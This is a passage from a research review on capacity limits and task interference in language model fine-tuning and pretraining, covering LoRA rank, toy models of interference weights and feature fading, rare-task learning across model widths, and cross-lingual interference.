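In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical material and also found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. Legal training left an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's general knowledge intact but lowered its multilingual score by 16.4%. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters faced the same trade-off between learning to answer science questions and keeping their earlier abilities. For pretraining on many languages, however, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) found in *ATLAS* that the penalty for adding languages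 shrinks in larger models.

Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is a property of the data. The Mistral map correlated at 0.88 with the Qwen3-32B map over the 18 effects on the three reasoning tasks (leaving out matching as a source), whereas a map from abstracts on cancer immunotherapy correlated with the two at only 0.28 and 0.55. The abstracts provided about a tenth as many test questions, so noise may explain part of the drop. The conclusion fits *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), which found that changes in training data affect a model with 57 million parameters and one with 760 million in much the same way. But the limit on trainable weights, the number of examples and the scoring rule, like the data, stayed the same as the Qwen3 models grew, and any of them could have kept the interference constant.

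### The size of the adapter

All the runs used LoRA, which trains a set of small matrices called an adapter. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change the output of each of the model's weight matrices. Siboni and Rostami used rank 16 at every model size. The 32B model had a larger adapter overall, but the adapter could still change each matrix's output in only 16 directions, as in the 0.6B model. If the sources competed for those directions, a larger model wouldn't have helped.

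*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) predicts from theory that adding tasks to a shared adapter will cause this kind of competition unless the adapter's rank grows roughly in line with the number of distinct directions the tasks need. *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026) gives some experimental support. Raising the rank from 4 to 32 improved joint training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 87.8 to 89.2, and reduced the benefit of removing conflicts between the tasks' gradients from 1.3 points to 0.7. Higher rank seems to relieve some interference, but these effects are far smaller than the ten-point drop that critiques caused on multi-hop questions.

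It's also unlikely that 6,000 short answers exceeded the adapter's capacity. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction sets, though low-rank adapters ran out of capacity on large datasets. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, so a rank-16 adapter has about 48 million. Critiques have the longest reference answers, averaging 37 words, so the 6,000 answers in a run contain at most about 220,000 words.

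Average accuracy on causal explanations in Qwen3-32B rose from 21.3% with one source to 32.5% with five, but it should have fallen if the adapter were running short of capacity. The number of sources explained only 11% of the variance between mixtures, while the choice of sources explained 77%. A general shortage of capacity also doesn't explain why critiques are so much worse for multi-hop questions than any other source.

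Higher rank can even increase the damage. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one task in one language at a time and tested them on other tasks and languages. As they raised the rank from 8 to 128, the share of scores that fell by at least one point rose from 3.8% to 18.8%. Each adapter learned from a single source, so this doesn't test competition between sources, but it does show that a small adapter can protect other tasks by limiting how much training changes the model. Repeating the training on mixtures with and without critiques, at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, would show how much the rank of 16 mattered.

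### Displaced examples

Every run had 6,000 examples, so adding a source left fewer examples of the others. A mixture of six sources has 1,000 examples of each, and a mixture of seven has 857. Critiques might therefore lower multi-hop accuracy simply by replacing more useful examples. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, found that programming helped mathematics but interfered with creative writing. Siboni and Rostami note that the best number of tasks in that study grew with the budget. This would be expected if displacing examples hurt performance, but the average task may also have become more helpful with more examples.

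Displacing examples from the other sources can't explain much of the harm from critiques, because any other seventh source would displace just as many. Qwen3-32B scored 32.1% on multi-hop questions after training on the other six sources, and 22.0% after training on all seven. It's hard to believe that losing 143 examples from each of those six lowered the score by ten points.

Siboni and Rostami also ran an experiment with no displacement, training models on the same definitions and critiques in both orders. In models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, multi-hop accuracy was 8.2 to 9.6 points higher when the definitions came last. At 4 billion parameters, the advantage grew to 15.1 points when the learning rate was constant instead of decaying, because a constant rate gives the last block more influence. The harm from critiques therefore depends on their position in training as well as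 their number, much as mathematics performance fell when QA training came after mathematics training.

In the main test, putting the more helpful source last worked for only one of the five pairs of sources, although the map suggested doing so for every pair. One pair showed the reverse effect.

Neither experiment shows which feature of critiques causes the harm. The source passages for the different task types overlapped only partly, so critiques may have differed from definitions in content as well as form.

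### Lost skill or changed style

Training on critiques may also have changed how the model writes its answers. Siboni and Rostami graded the open answers automatically. They converted each answer and GPT-5-mini's reference answer into embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and measured their cosine similarity. An answer counted as correct if the similarity was above 0.85, either for the whole text or on average when each sentence was paired with its best match. A correct answer in an unusual style could fail this test. For example, a model trained on critiques might answer a multi-hop question correctly but add doubts about the study's methods.

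Their own checks show that style can greatly affect the score. An answer with several sentences has two chances to pass, while a single sentence compared with a single-sentence reference has only one. The Mistral model wrote more than one sentence in 94% of its critiques when trained on all seven sources, but in only 0.2% when trained on the chosen mixture. The chosen mixture appeared to improve critiques by 8.6 points, but the improvement disappeared among single-sentence answers.

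The multi-hop result is more robust. Among single-sentence answers, the gain from the chosen mixture was 11.4 points in Qwen3-32B and 13.2 in the Mistral model, almost the same as among all answers. But when Siboni and Rostami counted only the sentence-by-sentence score, the Mistral gain fell from 13.8 points to 4.8. The number of sentences doesn't explain the interference, though some other feature of the writing might. An easy test would be to have experts grade a few hundred multi-hop answers from models trained with and without critiques.

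Habits of answering carry over from one task to another. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on one dataset at a time. Training on code raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 9.4 points, while training on arithmetic with short answers raised it by only 3.6. They suggest that code helped more because its answers are about as long as worked solutions to the problems. Training on mathematics lowered the code score by 1.05 points, but that is only 21 of 2,000 test problems, so it is weak evidence that transfer between the two is asymmetric.

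A much larger asymmetry in the same results seems to reflect a change in the kind of answer the model gave. Training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another cut its accuracy on product reviews from 63.6% to 5.9%. The reviews are positive, neutral or negative, so guessing would get about a third of them right. Because the model scored far below that, it had probably stopped using those labels properly. Training on the reviews barely changed accuracy on the sentence task, which went from 33.3% to 33.7%. But that task also has three possible answers, so the model was already at chance and had no ability on the task for the training to reduce.

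### Tasks that give and tasks that receive

Dymkiewicz and colleagues looked for tasks that generally help others (donors) and tasks that generally benefit from others (recipients). They trained nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on one of four multiple-choice benchmarks in one of 11 languages, using at most 300 examples, and compared the models' results before and after this training. The table gives, in percentage points, each task's average effect on the other three in the same language and their average effect on it.

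| Task | Effect on other tasks | Effect of other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +1.17 | −0.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | +1.11 | +0.03 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | +0.92 | +0.52 |
| Global-MMLU (academic knowledge) | +0.03 | +2.78 |

Training on the other tasks raised Global-MMLU scores a lot, but training on Global-MMLU barely improved the other tasks. The other tasks probably didn't teach the models much academic knowledge. A few hundred questions about everyday situations raised the Global-MMLU score by 2.55 points, while training on Global-MMLU in another language raised it by only 0.69. All three of the other tasks had similar effects, so the models may have learned something general about answering this kind of question.

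The training method may also explain why TruthfulQA is the best donor. The models learned to reproduce both the question and the full text of the answer for TruthfulQA, but only the answer for the other tasks. Dymkiewicz and colleagues call TruthfulQA a fragile recipient, but an average loss of 0.1 points is very small.

Giving each task a single donor score can hide important differences. In Qwen3-32B, multi-hop questions were an excellent source task for causal explanations but a harmful one for critiques. In the multiple-choice experiments, the source task explained only 2% of the variance in effects between tasks in the same language. The target task explained 49%, and most of the rest depended on the particular combination of source and target. Similarly, in steering, the measured behaviour mattered much more than the steered one.

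Dymkiewicz and colleagues count a case as harmful if the score fell by at least one point. This happened in 7.1% of cases where the task stayed the same and only the language changed. When the task changed, the rate was 11.4% in the same language and 9.5% in a different one. Some of these cases are probably noise, because each test had only 400 questions, so four fewer correct answers were enough to count as harm.

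They report harm by model size only for cases where the task stayed the same. The harm rate was 5.3% for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, 9.8% for those with between 2 and 7 billion, and 6.6% for larger ones. Harm doesn't fall steadily with size here either, but the groups contain different model families. The largest group has no Gemma models, which had more than twice the harm rate of the Llama models.

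## Limited width in models small enough to inspect

Siboni and Rostami found similar interference in Qwen3 models of very different sizes, but they could not see how much room each task's features had. In a tiny network, researchers can choose the width, and often the features too, so they can check whether a shortage of room causes harm and what form it takes.

### Interference weights

Limited width affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reproduce them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but the trained network also had connections between unrelated features, which they call interference weights. When they trained a second network from a different random start, its useful connections matched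 those of the first, but its unwanted ones did not. They present this as an informal note and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a real transformer. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters, and was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

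Part of this model's prediction depends only on the current token. A full table of how much each of the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token would have nearly 17 million entries. The model instead stores a 256-dimensional input vector and a 256-dimensional output vector for each token, about 2.1 million numbers in all. Each entry in the table is the dot product of an input vector and an output vector, so training can't adjust one entry without changing many others.

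Turner and colleagues worked out entries like these for the whole model. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that approximates the MLP's output using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, and added back the transcoder's error. They then calculated the strength of the connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that run through attention. This expanded the 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights.

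Each weight has two scores. Its effectiveness is roughly how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a weight w that leads to an output token, the score is

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability of the output token. A large weight can have almost no effect if its source is rarely active, or if the rest of the model keeps p close to zero. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss after removing it. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

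In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, so there would have been no reason for it to become large during training if the model had stored the table directly. But the weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because the rest of the model makes "utions" very unlikely. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second.

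Removing the least effective 70% of the 331 million weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), compared with a total loss of 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Turner and colleagues divided the weights into six families by the path they take, and in each family the most effective helpful weight they sampled was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

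Harmful weights are common, though. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% lowered the loss on average and 40% raised it, although some of these averages are indistinguishable from zero. The helpful effects added up to about 13 times as much as the harmful ones. Scaled up to the whole model by simple addition, the helpful weights would lower the loss by about 6 nats and the harmful ones would raise it by about 0.5, a substantial increase from weights that hardly matter individually. These estimates are very rough, because the effects don't simply add and a small share of the weights dominates the totals.

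It's less certain how much of this harm comes from limited width. Turner and colleagues don't compare models of different widths, and their model was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

### Whether amplification could make them matter

All these measurements describe a model running normally. Turner and colleagues don't amplify anything, so we can only infer what amplification would do.

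The effectiveness formula squares the source's activation. Multiplying that activation by 2.5, as Akhtar and colleagues did with their arithmetic neurons, would multiply the score by 6.25 if p stayed the same, but p would change too. Suppose an interference weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.01%, and the other logits stay fixed. Multiplying the source's activation by 2.5 adds another 3 to the logit, which raises the probability to only 0.2%. Multiplying it by 5 instead adds another 8 and raises the probability to 23%. An interference weight could therefore be harmless at moderate strengths and ruin the output at higher ones.

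Thresholds inside the network could have a similar effect. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network can filter out weak interference by subtracting a constant and setting any negative result to zero. If a feature receives interference of 0.2 and the constant is 0.3, it stays inactive. Multiplying the interference by 2.5 raises it to 0.5, and the feature becomes slightly active when it should be inactive.

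Features from different tasks may be especially vulnerable to interference. In one experiment, Olah and colleagues used two sets of features that were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. These weights do no harm in training, because no training example activates features from both sets. Turner and colleagues note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model from Anthropic, many weights between features had no effect across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together.

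Steering towards arithmetic in the middle of a poem could activate both arithmetic and poetry features, and a large negative weight between them would then suppress the poetry features. Amplifying the arithmetic features would do this only if they were already slightly active. The damage could also be mostly one-way. The weight from an arithmetic feature to a later poetry feature depends on the direction the arithmetic feature writes and the direction the poetry feature reads. The weight from a poetry feature to a later arithmetic feature depends on two other vectors, so it can differ in size and sign.

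The one-layer model would be a good place to test this. One could amplify a token or feature, measure the damage to other predictions, and repeat the experiment after removing the harmful weights. If most of the damage disappeared, interference weights caused it. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation for every weight but little for those that lead straight to the output, so the test could start with those.

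### Overlap, fading and readout misalignment

Training can also change the feature vectors themselves. Masip and colleagues describe three ways in which this makes a network forget:

- **Overlap:** a feature's vector rotates towards another feature's vector.
- **Fading:** the vector becomes shorter, so the network stores the feature more weakly.
- **Readout misalignment:** the vector changes, but later layers still read it in the old direction and at the old strength.

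Overlap between features lowers their allocated capacity. Fading also lowers a feature's capacity if the feature shares its direction with others. Readout misalignment does not always lower capacity, and when it doesn't, realigning the component that reads the feature can repair the damage.

In their toy model, each task has its own reader, a vector w that extracts the task's answer from the features. Training on task B changes the vector of feature i by

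Δφ_i = −η × (average of (ŷ − y) f_i) × w_B

where η is the step size, ŷ − y is the error in the prediction and f_i is the feature's activation. If feature i is inactive on all of task B's examples, f_i is always zero and the vector doesn't move. The best case is therefore two tasks that use entirely different features. Even then, an optimiser with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, can make the unused features fade.

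In theory, interference is worst when two tasks activate the same features but need them for opposite predictions. Features that are active but irrelevant to the new task may also become unreadable, because training on that task does not reward keeping them readable.

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions with 80 features in 20 dimensions and five tasks in sequence. Models forgot almost nothing when the tasks shared no active features. When tasks shared all their features, forgetting was worst if the old features were irrelevant to the new task, with a loss of 36% of the original performance. Opposite roles caused a slightly smaller loss of 33%.

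They also measured how much a newly fitted reader could recover. The table compares the losses in three of the conditions.

| Features shared | Role in the new task | Loss with the old reader | Loss with a new reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | Irrelevant | 26% | 12% |
| All | Opposite | 33% | 16% |
| All | The same | 21% | Almost none |

In the last row, strengthening did damage without any loss of capacity. The new task used the same features in the same way, and training on it made their vectors about 44% longer. The features were still perfectly readable, but the old reader was tuned to shorter vectors and gave wrong answers.

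The middle row is harder to fit into the three categories. Even a new reader lost 16%, although the features' allocated capacity and vector lengths had increased. Masip and colleagues suggest that interference between features cancelled out in the old arrangement, and that training on a conflicting task destroyed it. Realigning a reader may therefore not be enough when features overlap, and a rise in allocated capacity doesn't guarantee that performance on a task will be preserved.

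Adding layers before the features made forgetting worse. It greatly reduced the features' capacity when the tasks shared features, and caused some forgetting even when they didn't. Giving each task more readers also increased forgetting, because training then pushed the old features in more directions.

The practical test used a vision model instead of a language model. Masip and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify images from five pairs of categories, starting with dogs and trucks, and tracked the five most important features for each pair. Overlap stayed fairly stable, but the features' vectors shortened as the model learned later pairs. Realigning the classifier restored accuracy on the first pair but did little for the others, so fading seemed to be the main problem. Training used no weight decay, so learning the later pairs must have caused the fading.

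A second version, with a single classifier for all the categories, had more overlap. The balance between the mechanisms may therefore depend on how the tasks share their outputs, and Masip and colleagues call the vision results preliminary. Either fading or misalignment could explain quick recovery after retraining, as in Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

### Whether overlap predicts forgetting

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, examined the role of overlap more closely. They created 50 artificial features and gave each task a separate subset. A fixed random network turned the active features into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and another assigned the correct label. The trained model received only the signal and had to compress it to nine dimensions, or five in another version, before classifying it. While learning each new task, it also trained on some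 examples from earlier tasks, a common way to limit forgetting called replay.

Because they knew the features, they could activate one at a time and record the vector that the model produced. They call the vector's length, R, the feature's representation strength. The feature's superposition strength, S, is the sum of the squared projections of the other features' vectors onto its direction. Retention is the rate at which R changes during training. They fitted an equation that predicts retention from R, S and the time since the feature first appeared.

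Features lost strength fastest when they were weak and overlapped heavily with others. Among strong features, more overlap made little difference, and sometimes went with slightly better retention. Overlap also grew during training, apart from a dip at the start of each new task, so overlap alone didn't predict forgetting.

This fits the idea of allocated capacity quite well. In terms of these two measures, a feature's allocated capacity is R² / (R² + S), so a weak feature with a lot of overlap has little of it. Wasilewski and colleagues don't calculate allocated capacity, but their data could show whether it predicts retention as well as their fitted equation does.

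Their results also suggest that the best case in Masip and colleagues' model is fragile, since some features lost strength even though the tasks used separate features. This is probably because the toy model adjusts each feature's vector separately, whereas here a network with shared weights produces all the vectors, so changing the weights for one feature can change the vectors of others.

The main limitation is that retention measures a feature's strength, while a task's accuracy also depends on the classifier that uses it. A feature could therefore lose half its strength without changing any answers. The terms in the fitted equation also varied between runs, but weak, overlapping features remained more vulnerable.

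Wasilewski and colleagues also estimated how many directions each task occupied. Tasks with fewer features active at once spread over more directions, even though their features overlapped more. But tasks the model hadn't yet been trained on occupied about as many directions as tasks it had been trained on, so this measure is weak evidence of how much room training gives a task.

### How many hidden units two tasks need

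Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, used even smaller networks. Each network took four binary digits as input. The two easy tasks were copying the first digit and copying the third. The two hard tasks were computing whether the first two digits differed and whether the last two differed (the XOR function). Each network learned one task about the first two digits and one about the last two, using a shared layer of 1 to 20 hidden units. For every pair of tasks and every width, the researchers trained 100 networks from different random starts.

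The table gives average accuracy on a hard task when the other task was easy and when it was also hard. The next column gives the share of runs in which the average loss over all pairs was close to zero.

| Hidden units | Hard task, with an easy one | Hard task, with a hard one | Runs with near-zero loss | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% | 63% | 0% | −0.02 |
| 2 | 74% | 76% | 0% | 1.74 |
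| 3 | 96% | 87% | 0% | 2.31 |
| 4 | 99% | 98% | 53% | 2.04 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 2.01 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 2.00 |
| 7 to 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |

The last column is a correlation measure from physics and is unrelated to superposition strength. It adds up how consistently a network gets both tasks right or both wrong in the three pairs that include an easy task, then subtracts the same quantity for the pair of hard tasks. The result can exceed 2 only if what a network learns about one task depends on which task it learns alongside. It could never exceed 2 for a single network that performed all four tasks, so Wu and colleagues combine the results of four separately trained networks.

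S was highest at three hidden units, where the two hard tasks interfered with each other most clearly. Their gradients also conflicted most there, with an average cosine of −0.81. With seven or more hidden units, every run learned both tasks fully.

Seven units is more than the tasks require. Two hidden units are enough to tell whether two digits x₁ and x₂ differ. One computes x₁ − x₂, the other computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. Their sum is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they don't. Four units can therefore handle both hard tasks, and 53% of the runs with four units learned them. In the other runs, training didn't find a solution even though four units are enough, a failure that looks the same as a lack of capacity if only accuracy is measured.

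The narrowest networks, with two units, scored 100% on an easy task but only 74% on a hard one when they learned both. The easy task may have used capacity that the hard task needed. But Wu and colleagues didn't train any network on a hard task alone, so we don't know how well a network would have done on it without the easy task.

Gradient conflict isn't a reliable sign of a shortage of width either. It generally weakened in wider networks, but gradients still conflicted on average even in networks that learned both tasks perfectly. Tasks can also interfere with each other even when their gradients conflict little, as in Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

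Wu and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern when they adapted larger models with LoRA. In BERT, an older language model, S reached 2.22 at rank 2 for four dissimilar tasks, but it never exceeded 2 when the task was to recognise paraphrases in four languages. In Qwen3-8B, S peaked at only 2.05, at ranks 2 and 4, for a mixture of mathematics, reading and logic tasks. Each Qwen result comes from three runs, and some of the runs they compared had slightly different learning-rate schedules.

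S was no longer significantly above 2 in either model by rank 16. This mildly supports the view that the rank of 16 didn't cause the interference Siboni and Rostami found. However, their adapters learned up to seven kinds of exercise at once, while the adapters in these models learned only two tasks.

### From toy models to language models

Toy models show that having too few dimensions can cause interference, and that the damage can depend on how strongly the network stores each feature. But their designers usually create the shortage deliberately, for example by putting 80 features in 20 dimensions or compressing a signal to nine numbers. A trained language model may have plenty of dimensions for two particular tasks. Toy models also show that poor readout and unsuccessful training can cause similar damage.

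Most toy models also use features that occur independently, which makes overlap look more harmful than it may be in real text. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The network gave related words overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". Words with related meanings formed clearer clusters in a network with 200 dimensions than in one with 800, so the narrower network seems to have made more use of helpful overlap.

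The formula for allocated capacity counts all of this overlap as interference, so two related tasks could appear to compete for capacity when they are helping each other. But the overlap's benefit depends on the features occurring together as they did in training. Amplifying "December" in a passage about something else would also make "Christmas" look more likely, so overlap that is normally useful could still cause side effects when a feature is amplified.

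Real language models may also mix their features less than some toy models do. Arora and colleagues found that individual neurons give a sparse description of a model's computation, which suggests this is true of the MLP blocks but is weaker evidence about the narrower residual stream. Most language models also have many layers, which could either remove interference or make it worse. Turner and colleagues avoided this complication by using one layer and no normalisation, but measuring the helpfulness of every weight was impractical even there. In larger models, a more practical approach is to change the width and see whether the interference changes.

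## What happens to interference in wider models

The best evidence that interference shrinks in wider models comes from Huang and colleagues. They worked out which tasks a narrow network should fail to learn and checked the prediction in small networks. They then trained language models of five sizes on ordinary text mixed with rare, made-up tasks.

### Which features a narrow network keeps

The small networks learn a mixture of usually 32 regression tasks, in which they predict numbers from other numbers. Each task depends on its own features, which are directions in a 1,024-dimensional input at right angles to every other task's features. A shared layer compresses the input to N numbers, and a separate output layer for each task makes predictions from those numbers. The tasks therefore compete only for the N dimensions of the shared layer.

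Suppose task k makes up a fraction π_k of the examples, and its feature j carries an amount λ_kj of the task's signal. A network that lacks this feature makes an extra error of λ_kj on every example of the task. Averaged over all examples, the extra error is

u_kj = π_k λ_kj

This is the feature's utility. A network keeps the N features with the highest utility because this gives the lowest average error.

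For example, suppose a common task has a frequency of 0.85 and a rare one 0.15, and each has three features, with strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The four highest utilities are 0.85 and 0.21 (the common task's first two features), 0.15 (the rare task's first) and 0.09 (the common task's third). The table shows how much of each task's signal the best network of each width would miss, calculated from the rule rather than measured.

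| Width | Features kept (common, rare) | Missing if trained on one task alone | Common task, trained together | Rare task, trained together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 8% | 8% | 100% |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 0% | 8% | 27% |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 5 | 3, 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 6 | 3, 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A network of width 2 could learn most of the rare task if it trained on that task alone. When it trains on both tasks, it learns none of the rare task, but it learns the common task as well as it would alone. At width 3, it learns some of the rare task, but training on both still reduces performance on the rare task more than on the common one.

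Changing the mixture also affects the two tasks unequally. At width 3, raising the common task's share from 85% to above 90% makes the network drop the rare task completely, because the common task's third feature then has higher utility than the rare task's first. The rare task's share could rise from 15% to 50% before the common task lost anything more. The tasks are equally complex and their features don't overlap, so this asymmetry comes entirely from frequency.

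A complex task, whose signal is spread over many weak features, is harder to fit into a model than an equally common task with a few strong ones.

Trained networks followed the rule closely. In one test, each of 32 tasks had a single feature, so the rule predicted that the tenth most common task would need a width of 10, the twentieth a width of 20, and so on. The results matched these predictions as closely as the tested widths could show. Training ten times longer, for a million steps, didn't help the tasks for which the network was too narrow. Their failure therefore reflects a limit set by width, unlike the failures of some four-unit networks to learn two tasks that four units could handle.

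### Holding on to a rare task

The rule describes the outcome of training, but not how a wide network learns a task that rarely appears in its training data. Huang and colleagues explain this learning by what happens between one example of the rare task and the next.

Common tasks change the shared layer only through the part of their signal that the layer hasn't yet captured. If δ is this missing signal, weighted by frequency, and λ₁ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features, then the common tasks' combined gradient is at most 2√(λ₁δ). A wide network can capture nearly all of the common tasks' signal, which makes δ small. The common tasks then barely change the network, and the remaining dimensions are free for rare tasks.

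In a narrow network, learning a rare feature means giving up part of a common one. If an update turns the network's weakest common direction, with utility μ, by an angle θ towards a rare feature with utility u, the average loss changes by (μ − u) sin²θ. In the example above, the rare feature's utility is 0.15. At width 2, the weakest common direction's utility is 0.21, so the turn raises the loss and later training reverses it. At width 3, the weakest common direction's utility is 0.09, so the turn lowers the loss and training continues it.

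In a network with a single unit, training on the common task can quickly reverse progress on the rare task. Each step on the common task multiplies a small angle θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, about 82% of the rare task's progress remains after ten common steps and 13% after a hundred.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task's examples for 64 to 1,280 steps at a time, then put them all into one batch. After the longest gap, about 400 of the 512 examples in that batch came from the rarest task. The task's overall frequency was the same for every gap, so only the timing differed.

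Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each batch that contained it but forgot it before the next such batch, while wide networks retained enough for later batches to add to. Longer gaps between these batches hurt learning of the rare task at every width, but much more in narrow networks. The utility rule can't explain this because it depends on how often a task occurs, not when, so retention between examples must matter as well.

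### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The smallest had eight layers and the others had 16. The 16-layer models had residual streams 192 to 4,096 dimensions wide.

In the experiment, 100 randomly chosen tokens each had a secret value from 0 to 99. In one made-up task, the model received two of these tokens and had to predict whether the first had the smaller value. In the other, it had to add the two values modulo 100 and output the token with that sum. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing. A task's frequency ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

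Larger models learned rarer tasks, and learned to answer both the training pairs and pairs they had never seen. On the addition task, only larger models that saw addition examples frequently went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones.

The larger models were also better at language in general, so they might simply have been better at everything. To check this, the researchers compared models at points in training where their loss on ordinary text was the same. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes were about equally good at it. When it appeared once per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, while the larger ones kept improving. The larger models did so even though they had probably seen fewer examples of the task, since they reach a given loss on ordinary text with less training. This is strong evidence that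 small models are especially bad at rare tasks.

The timing of the examples also mattered, since giving a model 100 examples every 100 batches led to a higher loss on the task than giving it one example in every batch. Ordinary facts seem to follow a similar pattern. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall depends on a model's size and how common the topic is.

In the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer's residual stream encoded the secret order of the tokens. Copying the value along this direction from one example into another changed the answer as expected 96% of the time. Larger models and models that saw the task more often developed this direction sooner. In the addition task, larger models developed more of the periodic patterns that networks use to add numbers in a cycle.

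The gradient results are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues took the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured the cosine between the task's gradient and the gradient from ordinary text. It was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. They describe this as less interference in the larger model.

A positive cosine means that an update on ordinary text would also tend to improve the task, so the average of 0.10 isn't evidence of harm. The large swings from batch to batch are better evidence, because they suggest that ordinary text kept disturbing these neurons in the small model. Greater width would reduce these swings even if training had done nothing to separate the tasks, because random directions in a wider space are closer to right angles.

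These experiments also don't show which kind of added capacity mattered, because the wider models had more neurons, attention heads and parameters as well as a wider residual stream. But the results are convincing evidence that common tasks can prevent a small model from learning rare ones, and that this happens less in a larger model.

### Languages with equal amounts of text

Alastruey and colleagues trained models on 83 languages and found that languages with few resources, such as Irish and Lao, tended to be harmed more when another language was added to the training data. These languages also tended to do more harm to others, whereas the utility rule predicts that a task that is vulnerable because it is rare should do little harm.

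They trained a two-layer model on each language alone and on every pair of languages, then calculated the interference that language B causes for language A:

I(A, B) = (L_A − L_AB) / L_A

Here L_A is the loss on A after training on A alone, and L_AB is the loss on A after training on both. If adding B raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, the score is −0.1. All but one of the roughly 6,800 scores were negative. The exception was Bosnian, which benefited slightly from Croatian.

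Some of this harm may come from less training on each language rather than from sharing a model. Alastruey and colleagues report 10,000 training steps for every model, so unless the two-language models used larger batches, they trained only half as much on each language. That would raise the loss for nearly every pair, but it wouldn't explain why some languages harm their partners more than others do, or why Welsh harms its partners little but is itself harmed a lot.

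Frequency can't explain the differences either, because every language had 1 million training samples. Alastruey and colleagues suggest that text in low-resource languages is lower quality and therefore harder to fit. This makes a low-resource language vulnerable to interference and makes it harder for the model to learn a second language alongside it.

Their explanation is consistent with the utility rule. Suppose an easy language has features of strength 1, 1/4 and 1/9, while a hard one spreads the same total signal more evenly, at 0.5, 0.45 and 0.41. A layer of width 3 can hold either language alone. The table shows how much signal each language loses when it shares that layer equally with another, again calculated from the rule.

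| Language | Loss with an easy partner | Loss with a hard partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 17% | 27% |
| Hard | 30% | 47% |

Whichever language it is paired with, the hard language is harmed more than the easy one and does more harm to its partner. Its features are strong enough to displace the easy language's weaker ones, but there are too many of them to fit. The matrix is therefore consistent with competition for capacity, as long as low-resource text really is harder in this sense, but it doesn't confirm it because every model in the matrix was the same size.

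The matrix predicted some of the damage in larger, 24-layer models. Adding a low-interference language to Greek, Burmese or Dutch lowered accuracy on two classification tests by 1 to 7 percentage points, and choosing a high-interference language instead lowered it by another 0.7 to 3.9 points. In models with five languages, accuracy fell by 6 to 13 points even with low-interference partners, and choosing worse partners changed accuracy by less than another half point. The number of languages therefore mattered much more than which languages they were. Either crowding or less training on each language would explain this.

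Longpre and colleagues made a fairer comparison by measuring how much text a two-language model needs to match a model trained on the target language alone. A score of zero means it needs exactly twice as much, so sharing the model neither helps nor hurts. In models with 2 billion parameters, the effects were mostly similar in both directions, with larger asymmetries between more distant languages. Asymmetry might therefore fade in larger models, but the researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. The two studies also used different kinds of model, so size is only one possible reason they disagree.

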